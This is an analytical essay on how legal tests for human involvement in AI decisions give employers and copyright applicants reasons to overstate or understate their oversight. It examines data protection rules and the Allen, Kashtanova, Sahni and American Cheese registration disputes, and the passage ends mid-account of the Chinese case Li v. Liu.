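# How legal thresholds for human involvement shape what people report about their oversight of AI

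## What a human-involvement threshold is and why it affects reporting

A human-involvement threshold is a legal test that makes a right, duty, exemption or liability depend on whether, or how far, a human took part in what an AI system did. For example, United States copyright protects only what a human authored, so an artist who uses an image generator has a right to register only if she, rather than the generator, made the image. Thresholds also apply when an employer uses software to score job applicants. A manager's rejection of an applicant is an ordinary business decision, but if the software made the decision, data protection law in Britain and the European Union gives the applicant safeguards, including the chance to contest the result and have a person review it.

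Both of them know much more about what happened than the office or regulator they report to, and both benefit if the answer is "a human did it". So both have a reason to overstate, which means reporting more human control over the system than there was, whether knowingly or by mistake. Understating means reporting less than there was. A well-known case similar to the artist's is that of Jason Allen, who tried to register a picture he had made with the generator Midjourney.

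### What hangs on the human part

Copyright and patent law grant rights based on the human contribution. An applicant therefore has reason to exaggerate a small contribution or leave out the AI's role.

Data protection law exempts decisions with enough human involvement from some requirements. In the UK, the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which the statute defines as those taken with no meaningful human involvement. California has a similar rule, and businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business stays outside them if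 its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An article in the National Law Review advises that a company with enough human involvement can avoid the "burdensome compliance activities".

That advice is legitimate, since a regulator that exempts human decisions presumably wants more of them. But according to the same article, the reviewing will probably fall to fairly senior people, which is expensive. The company has a reason both to put real reviewers in place and to say that it has, and saying so is cheaper.

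In liability cases, whether a party benefits from overstating or understating human involvement depends on whose involvement is at issue. A company facing a lawsuit may want to understate its own by arguing that the system acted by itself and nobody at the company chose the outcome. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some AI developers tried that defence, and section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred it since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", but may still dispute causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

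Comparative fault matters because a company can also escape blame by overstating the role of some other person, such as a driver or a caseworker. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, recounts the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The three technology companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had operated it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he objects that the people who chose the system were left out of the account.

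### What counts as meaningful

Regulators added the word "meaningful" because an exemption for human decisions would be trivial to claim if any human involvement counted. Human involvement is meaningful when a person considers the case and has the authority, competence and real opportunity to change the outcome before it takes effect. Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without considering whether it is right.

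In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists five conditions for human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. These conditions apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement either.

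One of the ICO's examples of a decision that passes the human-involvement threshold is a warning for lateness. The clocking-in system flags an employee, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue the warning. Whether the decision passes depends on that review, but an outsider who sees only the warning letter cannot tell whether the manager thought about it or just signed.

### Lies, mistakes and token reviewers

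Some inaccurate reports are deliberate. The artist says she produced the composition when she knows the generator did, or the employer says managers read the applications when it knows nobody does.

Some people who misreport their part in AI-assisted work do so sincerely, and there is good evidence of how easily this happens. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people each produced 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the sea, and wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, the participants saw the sentences again and said where the idea and the wording had come from. When both were their own, they identified the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea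 and they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time, and usually took the chatbot's idea for their own. When the idea was theirs and the sentence was the chatbot's, they were right 64.0% of the time, and otherwise credited the chatbot with their idea. Their average confidence was about 80 out of 100 in both mixed cases, against 85 for work that was all their own, so they had little sense of how much less accurate they were.

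Nobody in that experiment stood to gain from a wrong answer. An artist who has spent weeks prompting, selecting and retouching, and who wants the registration, seems less likely to answer accurately. The experiment's percentages will not carry over to pictures, though, because it used ideas of one to three keywords, which are very different from pictures. A company can make a similar mistake without any failure of memory if head office describes the written procedure and nobody there has watched what managers do with the scores.

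Adding a token reviewer is different because it changes the facts to make the report literally true. The employer assigns someone to click "approve" on each rejection and can then accurately say that a human approved every one. The legal conclusion that the involvement was meaningful is still false, though the employer may well believe it. A conscientious reviewer can also become a token one after some months of recommendations that all looked fine.

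A reviewer may be meaningfully involved in only some decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers systems that warn the reviewer only about uncertain predictions. The reviewer may think hard about those and approve the rest without scrutiny, yet a company could describe both as "human review". Under the ICO's draft test, the company would have to assess each decision separately, and those approved without scrutiny would count as solely automated.

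### When misreporting pays

Let B be the benefit of overstating, p the chance that anyone checks, q the chance that a check can tell a true report from a false one, and L the total loss if the check exposes the report. In expectation, overstating pays when

B > p × q × L

In an invented example, an employer saves B = 20,000 by claiming that its managers decide. The regulator checks one in fifty such employers (p = 0.02), and a check has a 50% chance of exposing a sham review (q = 0.5). Exposure costs the employer L = 500,000 in fines, legal fees and redoing old decisions. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 5,000, which leaves the employer 15,000 ahead. Misreporting stays profitable until p × q reaches B ÷ L, or 0.04.

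The regulator could deter misreporting by inspecting four times as many employers (p = 0.08). If the evidence were good enough for every check to settle the matter (q = 1), p = 0.04 would provide the same deterrent with half as many inspections. Better evidence can therefore replace some of the extra inspections, but not all of them, because even perfect evidence at the old inspection rate only brings the expected loss to 10,000. If q is below 0.04, misreporting is still profitable even when the regulator inspects every employer. q is probably that low when an inspector asks whether humans review the decisions and accepts a policy document as an answer. Planting wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them is one way to raise q.

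Suppose a token reviewer costs 3,000 and clicks "approve" on every file. The logs now show human approval, which cuts the probability q of a loss L of 10,000 from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected loss falls from 5,000 to 1,000, a saving of 1,000 after the reviewer's cost. L probably falls too, because a regulator would view a mistake about what "meaningful" means more leniently than a false statement.

The model leaves out a lot. Many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Reputation belongs on both sides of the inequality, because a claim of human review attracts customers, but being caught in a false one drives them away. Someone who sincerely misremembers isn't weighing benefits against penalties, so a higher penalty won't correct her mistake, though a record made while she worked might.

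Checkers can also wrongly condemn an honest reporter. If a check does so with probability f, honest reporters also face an expected loss, so overstating is worthwhile when B > p × (q − f) × L. With f = 0.3 in the invented example, the deterrent shrinks from 5,000 to 2,000. This problem arises with the most obvious evidence, the share of recommendations that reviewers leave unchanged. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that a high share may mean that the model is strong or that the review is a formality. An inspector who treats a high share as proof of rubber-stamping raises both q and f.

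### The case that thresholds invite superficial oversight

Green made the general argument about token reviewers before California and the UK adopted their present rules. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions or attach protections to them. Read literally, these rules don't apply to a decision if a human is even nominally involved, so an institution has a reason to add one. (Green credits this point to Veale and Edwards and to Wagner.) He adds that public bodies usually have a human make the final decision anyway, particularly in high-stakes settings such as criminal justice and child welfare, so the rules miss many of the cases that cause public anger.

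As early as 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in draft guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid the rules "by fabricating human involvement", a line that the campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed. Green found seven documents that go beyond "solely" and require "meaningful" human input, but objected that none of them gives a standard for recognising it. The ICO and California now have tests for this, so his objection is partly out of date.

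His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people oversee algorithms badly even when they have every formal power to disagree. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. If Green is right, a reviewer could meet all five of the ICO's conditions without improving anything, and the employer's report of meaningful involvement would be true but of little use.

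Green argued from the wording of the rules and did not count how many organisations respond to the incentive by adding a token human. The closest data is in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment. Only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", meaning that a person decides and the output is one input, and infers that many systems keep some human involvement. The ICO may be right, but companies whose managers never review the output would have chosen the same label. The assessment also cites a government survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they check outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, companies have reason to overstate their checking,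 and the survey covers AI use in general. The ICO looked more closely at recruitment and concluded, in a passage quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, that "a greater range of safeguards will need to apply" than it had found in place.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names, by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of using phrases like "human in the loop" to show a system in the best light without saying what the human does. Humanwashing need not involve a false statement, because the phrase is vague enough to be true of almost anything. The paper partly blames lawmakers, because the proposed EU AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role and so would have rewarded companies for mentioning a human and saying no more. However, the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). *Humanwashing*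 also goes too far in suggesting that people lose all protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) once a human is involved. For example, they still have the right to see their personal data, whether or not a human made the decision.

Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has, and to suspect humanwashing where no effect is evident. This is a sensible first question but a poor test because, as Kasneci and Kasneci explain, a careful reviewer of a very good system also has little visible effect.

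### Approving a decision and overseeing it

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two positions that people conflate when they describe oversight in terms of loops. A human can be a gate, meaning the process produces no decision without their contribution, or a switch, meaning the system decides by default but the person can step in to stop or change what it does. For example, a person is a gate if the computer acts only once they approve, and a switch if it acts unless they veto within a set time.

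On this account, the reviewer who clicks to approve the employer's rejections is part of the decision, because no rejection goes out without her. But she isn't overseeing the system, because an overseer must be prepared, and in a position, to monitor it and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. By contrast, a vigilant supervisor who watches a well-functioning system all year without intervening is overseeing it, because he would have stopped a bad decision. His oversight is hard for anyone checking a report to verify, because it changed no outcome.

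Baum and Laux read Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", as a rule that a gate can satisfy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for a switch. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to defer to it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* likewise argues that Article 14 requires more than a human's presence. It gives 2 December 2027 as the postponed start date of these duties for the Act's main list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring.

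Regulators have always asked for somewhat more human involvement than the wording of Article 22 strictly demands, and the ICO's draft calls for someone with an overseer's training and authority to review every decision before it takes effect. Suppose one lender employs an attentive specialist who monitors thousands of automatic loan decisions and can halt any of them. It would have to report nearly all of those decisions as solely automated. A competitor that employs a tired clerk to approve each decision can at least argue that it owes applicants no safeguards. By Baum and Laux's reasoning, the specialist may well protect applicants better, but a lender that wants the exemption has more reason to hire the clerk.

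## What applicants told the US Copyright Office: Allen, Kashtanova and Sahni

A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, but left open how much a person must contribute when she works with a machine. Copyright begins as soon as somebody makes a work, but the owner of an American work must register it before she can sue for infringement. The registration certificate also creates a presumption that her copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are correct.

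The application form asks who the author is and what material, if any, the applicant excludes, or disclaims, from the claim. Applicants must disclaim anything they did not create if it is more than *de minimis* (trivial). The duty is much older than generative AI. For example, an applicant who reissues a public domain novel with a new introduction and illustrations must disclaim the novel, according to the government's brief in Jason Allen's case, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2023 the Office issued guidance applying the duty to AI-generated material. A disclaimer of a few words is enough, and the Office does not want a list of tools or an estimate of how much each one contributed.

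The Office examines about half a million applications a year, and relies on what applicants submit and on its correspondence with them. An examiner often can't tell from a finished picture who or what composed it. Applicants also have to decide for themselves whether the law requires a disclaimer. They must disclaim expression that the AI produced and they did not, but an artist can use AI as an assisting tool and still be the author of everything in the picture. An applicant who sincerely believes that she authored an image by writing prompts will leave the disclaimer box empty, and so will one who knows that she didn't and hopes the Office won't ask.

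### Allen's 624 prompts

On 21 September 2022, Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that had won an art competition in Colorado. He named himself as its only author and did not mention AI. The Office learned from national press coverage that he had used Midjourney, so the examiner wrote to ask how he had used it and what his prompts were.

Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time Midjourney produced a grid of four images, and he could pick one and ask for variations on it. When he found an image acceptable, he enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program, Gigapixel AI. He would not hand over the prompts, because revealing them "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick". Instead, he described the kinds of things they specified, such as the subject, tone, use of colour, composition, and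 style or era.

The examiner accepted that Allen's editing had "added new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering the picture if he limited his claim to his own contributions. Allen declined, twice asked the U.S. Copyright Office to reconsider, lost both times, and sued in September 2024. According to the Office, he could probably have registered the picture if he had agreed to limit his claim.

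That registration would have been worth little to Allen. The people, poses, composition and lighting in the final picture are nearly identical to those in the Midjourney image, so a registration limited to his retouching would leave others free to copy almost everything a viewer notices. The photography site PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) quotes his complaint that the Office's decision left him with "no recourse against others who are blatantly and repeatedly stealing my work". He therefore stood to gain most of the picture's commercial value by claiming all of it.

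Allen may not have meant to deceive anyone when he left the disclaimer box empty. His use of Midjourney was public knowledge, the Office had not yet published its guidance on AI, and he has argued ever since that he is the author of the whole picture. If he believed that in September 2022, he had nothing to disclaim. The withheld prompts count against him more than the empty box does. An artist may have good reasons to keep her methods private, but Allen was asking the Office to accept that his prompts controlled the image while withholding the evidence that could have shown it.

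### Whether prompting is authorship

Allen bases his legal argument largely on a comparison with photography. Photographers hold copyright in pictures that owe much to luck, so he says the Office applies a double standard when it requires people who use AI to have precise control. He also says that he chose the scene, the elements and the tone, and refined them over 600 times. He relies too on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which an appeals court remarked that an artist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental result as her own.

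In reply, the Office distinguishes ideas, which nobody can own, from the particular way a work expresses them. It compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The painter is the author, even if the collector worked hard and has excellent taste. On photography, the Office cites the Supreme Court's 1884 decision in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, which treated a portrait photographer as an author because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The photographer owns only what reflects such decisions. On the clap of thunder, the Office says that the slip was the engraver's own, whereas Allen wants to adopt what a machine produced.

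The Office cites examples from Midjourney's documentation and an earlier case to show how little prompts controlled the images. One prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Another was for a white bunny with low ears, but several of the bunnies had high ones. Midjourney warned users in its documentation that if they asked for a party with "no cake", the image would probably include a cake, and that the system would randomise anything they left out.

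Allen treats his 624 prompts as evidence of control, while the Office treats them as evidence that he lacked it and had to keep trying until he got something acceptable. The Office adds that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last.

The Office is more persuasive than Allen about the details of the image. Allen never claimed to have specified the number of people, the colours of particular dresses or where the light came from, so something else must have determined them. The Office's argument is weaker on the process as a whole. The owl pitchers show how much images vary when the prompt stays the same, but Allen says he revised his prompts in response to what he saw. Someone who does that hundreds of times may greatly influence the result, even if each image is partly random. Allen's prompts and intermediate images might have shown how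 much he influenced it.

Nobody verified Allen's count of 624 prompts. The Office didn't need to, because it holds that effort is irrelevant to authorship. If it instead granted copyright after a fixed number of prompts, many applicants would soon report that number.

The Office limits its argument to the tool Allen used, and says his case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that prompts alone were unlikely to be enough for authorship given the technology of the time. An artist who has told a current model to move one figure to the left and dim the lamp behind it has a better claim to the composition than Allen had, but it is much less obvious what she should disclaim on the application form.

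By May 2026, both sides had filed their full arguments, but the Colorado court had not ruled. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a post on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, expected the ruling to be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough for an AI-assisted work. The ruling might be narrower than that, because Allen is challenging an agency's decision. The judge reviews the record the Office had and asks mainly whether the Office acted arbitrarily. The Office says that even if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration.

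### The comic book that kept its words

Kristina Kashtanova accepted the kind of limited registration that Allen refused. In September 2022 the Office registered Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* on an application that did not mention AI. It then came across the artist's social media posts about making the pictures with Midjourney and began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" and argued through a lawyer that Midjourney had only been a tool.

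In February 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova had written the text and had selected and arranged the images and words on each page, but was not the author of the images. It replaced the original registration with a new one covering the text, selection and arrangement. It also accepted in principle that an artist's edits to individual images could count as human authorship.

Kashtanova hardly hid her use of Midjourney, since she had posted about it and printed its name on the book's cover. The Office's position was that it could not learn from the name alone that a program had made the pictures. An honest applicant could easily miss this, because she may think she has been open when all her followers know how she works, even if the form the Office relies on doesn't mention it.

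Kashtanova also gave up less by accepting the compromise than Allen would have. A comic book without rights in its individual pictures still has a story, dialogue and page layouts to protect, whereas Allen had a single picture. An applicant's willingness to disclaim AI material probably depends a good deal on how much they can still protect.

### Sahni's co-author

Unlike Allen and Kashtanova, Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, named the AI on the form. He gave an app called RAGHAV a sunset photograph he had taken with his phone, Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. The app produced a picture of his sunset in Van Gogh's style, and Sahni called it *Suryast*. On 1 December 2021 he applied to register it in the United States, listing himself and RAGHAV as authors and giving RAGHAV's year of birth as 2020.

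Sahni registered the picture in Canada on the same day, again with RAGHAV as co-author. India's copyright office also registered the two as co-authors, but later issued a notice of withdrawal. Sahni calls these applications "legal test cases", according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic that is asking the Federal Court to strike out or correct the Canadian registration.

Sahni has changed his description of RAGHAV several times. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), the letter in which its Review Board finally refused him registration, includes the descriptions he gave in the United States up to 2023. His Canadian description is in a 2025 court filing, *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, and his latest American one is in his May 2026 lawsuit, which PetaPixel quotes.

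| Date | Where | How Sahni described RAGHAV | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | US application | Co-author of the artwork | The Office asked for details |
| December 2021 | Canadian application | Co-author | Automatic registration |
| April 2022 | US, 17-page explanation | Made a contribution "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own | Refusal, June 2022 |
| September 2022 | US, first request to reconsider | Sahni asked to remove it as an author | Refusal, April 2023 |
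| July 2023 | US, second request | An "assistive" tool that applied colours and style mechanically, as Photoshop does | Final refusal, December 2023 |
| 2025 | Canadian court | Co-author that exercised "skill and judgement" | Still pending in July 2026 |
| May 2026 | US lawsuit | Software that he used to modify his photograph, under his creative control | New case |

The basic facts of one photograph, one painting and one number stay the same throughout, but the account of who decided how the picture would look changes. In the American request of July 2023, RAGHAV followed Sahni's directions. In the Canadian filing two years later, RAGHAV chose where and how to apply shade and brushstrokes, and Sahni "cannot claim to be the sole author". In the American lawsuit, he is again claiming authorship for himself.

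Some of this is ordinary legal argument. "Author" is a legal label, the two countries have different statutes, and an applicant whose first theory fails may try another. But how much the app decides is a question of fact, and the answer is the same in both countries, so either the American account overstates Sahni's control or the Canadian account understates it. The Review Board noticed the conflict within its own file and wrote that the July 2023 description "inaccurately minimizes RAGHAV's role".

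Sahni gave his earliest account before anyone had refused him, which counts in its favour, but as a lawyer who wanted to test whether an AI could be a co-author, he had his own reason to emphasise the machine's contribution. The technical evidence is better, and it supports the Board on the brushwork and colours. RAGHAV follows a method from a Google research paper, in which the model generates a new image with the content of one picture and the style of another, predicting how the style should look on things that are new to it.

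The Board overstated Sahni's lack of control over the layout, however. It wrote of the sunset, clouds and building that he "did not control where those elements would be placed". Yet it had just explained that the app keeps the content of the photograph, which Sahni had framed himself. He argues in his lawsuit that the photograph fixed the relative location of each feature. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that his case may be stronger than Allen's for that reason, and notes that it is unclear what he should disclaim. The Board's answer was that he could register the photograph separately, which would protect the photograph but not the Van Gogh version.

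Changing his description of RAGHAV did not help Sahni. The Board said that it would have refused him even if RAGHAV were only a filter, because choosing a filter's strength is too trivial to count as authorship. Still, the change fits his incentives. He presented RAGHAV as a tool in the United States, where a non-human co-author was an obstacle, but kept it as a co-author in Canada, where he was defending a certificate that already named it as one.

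The Canadian registration had gone through because nobody examined it. CIPPIC quotes the Canadian Intellectual Property Office as saying that it does not check who owns a work or anything else an applicant enters, and that its online system issues certificates instantly. When CIPPIC complained, the office declined to amend the register and suggested going to court. CIPPIC did so in July 2024, and two years later the case was still open, with Music Publishers Canada (2026) filing submissions as an intervener. Sahni answers that a Canadian certificate only raises presumptions, which an opponent can rebut in a lawsuit. This is true, but until somebody brings such a lawsuit, the public register lists an app as an author.

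The US Copyright Office questioned Sahni's application because he had named RAGHAV on the form. Had he listed only himself, the examiner might well have registered *Suryast* as an ordinary digital artwork. After the refusal of April 2023, his lawyer, Alex Garens, predicted in Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted ‘derivative’ work* that if creators lost protection by using AI tools, some would stop using them and others would continue "without disclosing their use to the US Copyright Office". Garens was arguing for a looser rule on behalf of a client, and he offered no evidence that anyone was doing this. But he was right that applicants had an incentive not to disclose, because disclosure had exposed his client's application to scrutiny.

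### Counting the disclaimers

Many applicants do disclose their use of AI. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, told a Senate subcommittee that by 12 May 2026 it had registered more than 7,000 claims in which the applicant disclaimed AI-generated material (Perlmutter, 2026, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*). That total is about 0.4% of the roughly 1.6 million applications the Office would have examined in the 38 months after its March 2023 guidance, at its usual rate of half a million a year.

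The share has been rising. By mid-December 2023, the Office had granted about 100 such registrations that year, and in January 2025 it reported "hundreds" in total. If "hundreds" meant fewer than 1,000, more than 6,000 came in the next 16 months, or about 0.9% of the applications in that period.

Even 0.9% may seem suspiciously low given how many people use image generators and chatbots. But the ratio cannot show under-reporting without a second number. Let d be the share of applications that disclaim AI material, and u the share that ought to. The proportion of applicants who should disclaim but fail to is then

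1 − d/u

With d at 0.9%, the proportion is 10% if u is 1%, and 91% if u is 10%. Counting disclaimers says nothing about u.

Several things could make u small. Many applications cover works made without AI, including works made years ago. Artists who used AI only as an assisting tool, or whose work contains only a trivial amount of its output, have nothing to disclaim. Someone whose picture came entirely from a generator has no claim to register, so she won't apply if she knows the rule and is honest. The 7,000 also leaves out applicants who, like Sahni, disclosed AI material and were refused, so the share who disclose is somewhat higher than the share counted.

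Without a sample, any guess at u, including mine, would be unreliable. The Office could estimate it by picking a few hundred applications at random and asking each applicant for drafts, prompts and working files. It has about 450 full-time staff for all its duties and may feel it has other priorities, but the sample would be small compared with half a million examinations. Part of the under-reporting may come from confusion about what needs disclaiming, and Perlmutter promised further guidance on disclaimers later in 2026.

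The three disputes don't show how often applicants fail to disclose their use of AI. The Office learned of Allen's use from the press, Kashtanova's from social media and Sahni's from his own application form. It would not have learned in any of these ways about an applicant who used Midjourney and told nobody.

### What an inaccurate application costs

Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a registration based on an inaccurate application still allows its owner to sue, unless the applicant both included the information and knew it was inaccurate, and the Register would have refused registration if she had known the truth. A court that faces such an allegation must ask the Register about the second condition. For a picture like Allen's, she would very likely say that she would have refused, since the Office refused to register his without a disclaimer.

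Knowledge is harder to prove because the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that a mistake about the law can excuse an applicant just as a mistake about the facts can. An illustrator who generates a picture from prompts and registers it as entirely her own knows how she made it. But if she sincerely thinks that writing the prompts made her the author, she does not know that her application is inaccurate, and the registration remains valid. The Court added that judges need not believe every applicant who claims ignorance, and that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing it. An illustrator who registers pictures for a living would have some trouble explaining why she had not read the guidance the Office published in 2023.

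Section 411(b) thus separates deliberate misstatement from sincere error more clearly than most rules that depend on human involvement, but it also requires an opponent to prove what the applicant was thinking when she filled in the form.

Opponents sometimes succeed in getting a registration invalidated. The U.S. Copyright Office cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a federal court in New Mexico did so because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. That case was about human collaborators, but the same reasoning would apply to an applicant who knowingly claimed a generator's output. Neither Allen's nor Sahni's application can lead to such a ruling on concealed AI use, because the Office refused both, leaving no registration to invalidate.

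The Office can also cancel a registration itself, as it did with Kashtanova's, but it first has to discover the problem. American copyright law has no counterpart to the proceedings in which a competitor can oppose or cancel a trademark, so a rival who suspects that a registered picture came from Midjourney can do little until the owner sues somebody. The Copyright Act makes it a crime to knowingly misstate a material fact in an application, but the maximum fine is $2,500.

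The loss L in the inequality B > p × q × L is therefore small when the Office is the one that finds out. Kashtanova lost a claim to images that the Office says were never protected, and ended up with roughly the registration that full disclosure would have produced. This was fair for an honest mistake, but a dishonest applicant would have faced much the same outcome, plus a modest risk of the fine, so she would have lost little by trying.

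Both p and q are much higher in litigation than at the Office, because a defendant facing a large damages claim has a strong reason to attack the registration and can demand the artist's working files and account history. If the attack succeeds, the artist may lose the lawsuit and have to pay the other side's legal fees. The system therefore polices valuable works fairly well if their owners go to court. It does little about the much larger number of registrations that people use only in licensing negotiations or warning letters, where the recipient sees a government certificate and has no right to see anything else.

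The same demand for files can hurt an honest artist. If she painted over most of a generated image but kept only the final version, she may be unable to show which parts are hers, and a judge may take the missing drafts as a sign that she is hiding something. Allen could at least have produced his prompts, and the applicant for *A Single Piece of American Cheese* had stronger evidence, a recording of his work that he sent to the Office.

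## Recording the creative process as proof of authorship

Kent Keirsey ran Invoke, a company that sold image-generation software to professional artists and studios. In 2024 he used the software to make *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a stained-glass portrait of a woman with three eyes, spaghetti for hair and a slice of cheese melting on her head. AI generated every part of the picture, but Keirsey could show how he had put the parts together because he had kept a process record. A process record is made during the work and shows what the person did, for example through a screen recording or saved intermediate versions.

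### Ten minutes of inpainting

In *Cheese and AI*, Patry (2025) describes how Keirsey made the image, drawing on a paper Invoke published about the case. Keirsey typed a short prompt asking for fractured glass, faces in the facets and "spaghetti noodle hair", plus a negative prompt listing things to avoid, such as blur. The model returned three images. He chose one, put it on a larger digital canvas and began inpainting, which means marking a region and having the model regenerate only that part. He did this more than 35 times in about ten minutes, adding the third eye, the cheese, an upper body and some internal organs. Each time he accepted a result, the software stored it as a separate layer.

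The US Copyright Office refused the application in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke then sent a time-lapse video of the session and an explanation of what Keirsey had done, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. According to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025), the Office changed its mind after viewing the video. Winshel's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) adds that the Office's letter mentioned the parts Keirsey had selected and the prompts he had revised.

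The registration doesn't cover the whole picture, because Invoke (2025) claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces but not the pieces themselves. American law has long protected an original arrangement of material that the arranger doesn't own, as in an anthology or a collage. The Office had already applied that rule to the pages of Kashtanova's comic book, and here it applied it within a single image. Copying the whole portrait may therefore infringe, but reusing only the slice of cheese probably doesn't. When Winshel wrote, no court had decided how much such a registration protects.

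Allen reported at least 624 prompts and did not get a registration, while Keirsey got one for ten minutes of work. Patry thought Keirsey's changes were slight, and attributed the Copyright Office's reversal to Invoke's ability to demonstrate the choices behind them. The two applicants also differed in their claims and their tools. Keirsey claimed only the arrangement, a limit Allen would not accept, and he used a tool that let him decide where each element went.

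The Office had also settled its policy in a report on AI and copyright, published the day before the registration. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Office wrote that tools for editing regions of an image, "unlike prompts alone", can let a user control where individual elements go. So the examiner who reconsidered *American Cheese* had both better evidence and a clearer rule, and nobody outside the Office can tell how much each contributed to the decision.

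The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World objects that inpainting is just more prompting, although its author had argued for this kind of protection for nearly two years. The objection is right about what appears in each region, since the model drew the cheese. But Keirsey decided to put something on top of the head, and a video can show that sort of decision.

### The company that sold the tool

Invoke was open about its commercial interest. It wrote that it had wanted to find the "floor", the least human input that the Office would accept, and Keirsey said that customers needed guidance from the Office before they would feel confident using AI in production. Invoke announced the registration on 10 February 2025 and, in the same press release, introduced Provenance Records, a feature that logs the models, reference images and settings behind an image and embeds them in the image file. Some corporate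 clients already had it, and Invoke now turned it on by default for everyone. Patry credits the feature with supplying the evidence for *American Cheese*.

Invoke's commercial motive makes the case a poor guide to how an ordinary applicant would fare. The company designed the picture as a test, owned the software and had the law firm Cooley to argue for it. The motive doesn't make the video false, and the Office could watch it and judge for itself.

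Invoke also described Provenance Records as a "guide for compliant image creation", and planned to match it more closely to the documentation the Office asks for. An artist who is happy with her first generated image might then regenerate thirty patches of it just to have edits to show. Her record would be accurate, but she would be doing much the same as an employer who adds a token reviewer. Her defence is better than the employer's if the patches really change the picture, because she has then arranged something. If she accepts every result, an attentive examiner could see that from the recording.

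### Re-creating the process for a Chinese court

The legal scholar Zhang (2025) explains in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* that an author in China can sue without registering first, and that the authorities don't examine the substance of the registrations they receive. The first time a claimant has to prove how he made a picture may therefore be in court, against an opponent.

In *Li v. Liu* (Beijing Internet Court, 2023), Li generated a portrait of a young woman with the open-source model Stable Diffusion, and Liu used it without permission to illustrate a poem. Li had no recording of the original session. He submitted a video, made afterwards, in which he repeated the process from downloading the software onwards. He entered his prompts and settings to get a first picture, changed the weight of an add-on model, changed the seed, and finally added words such as "shy" and "coolpose", which produced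 the disputed picture.

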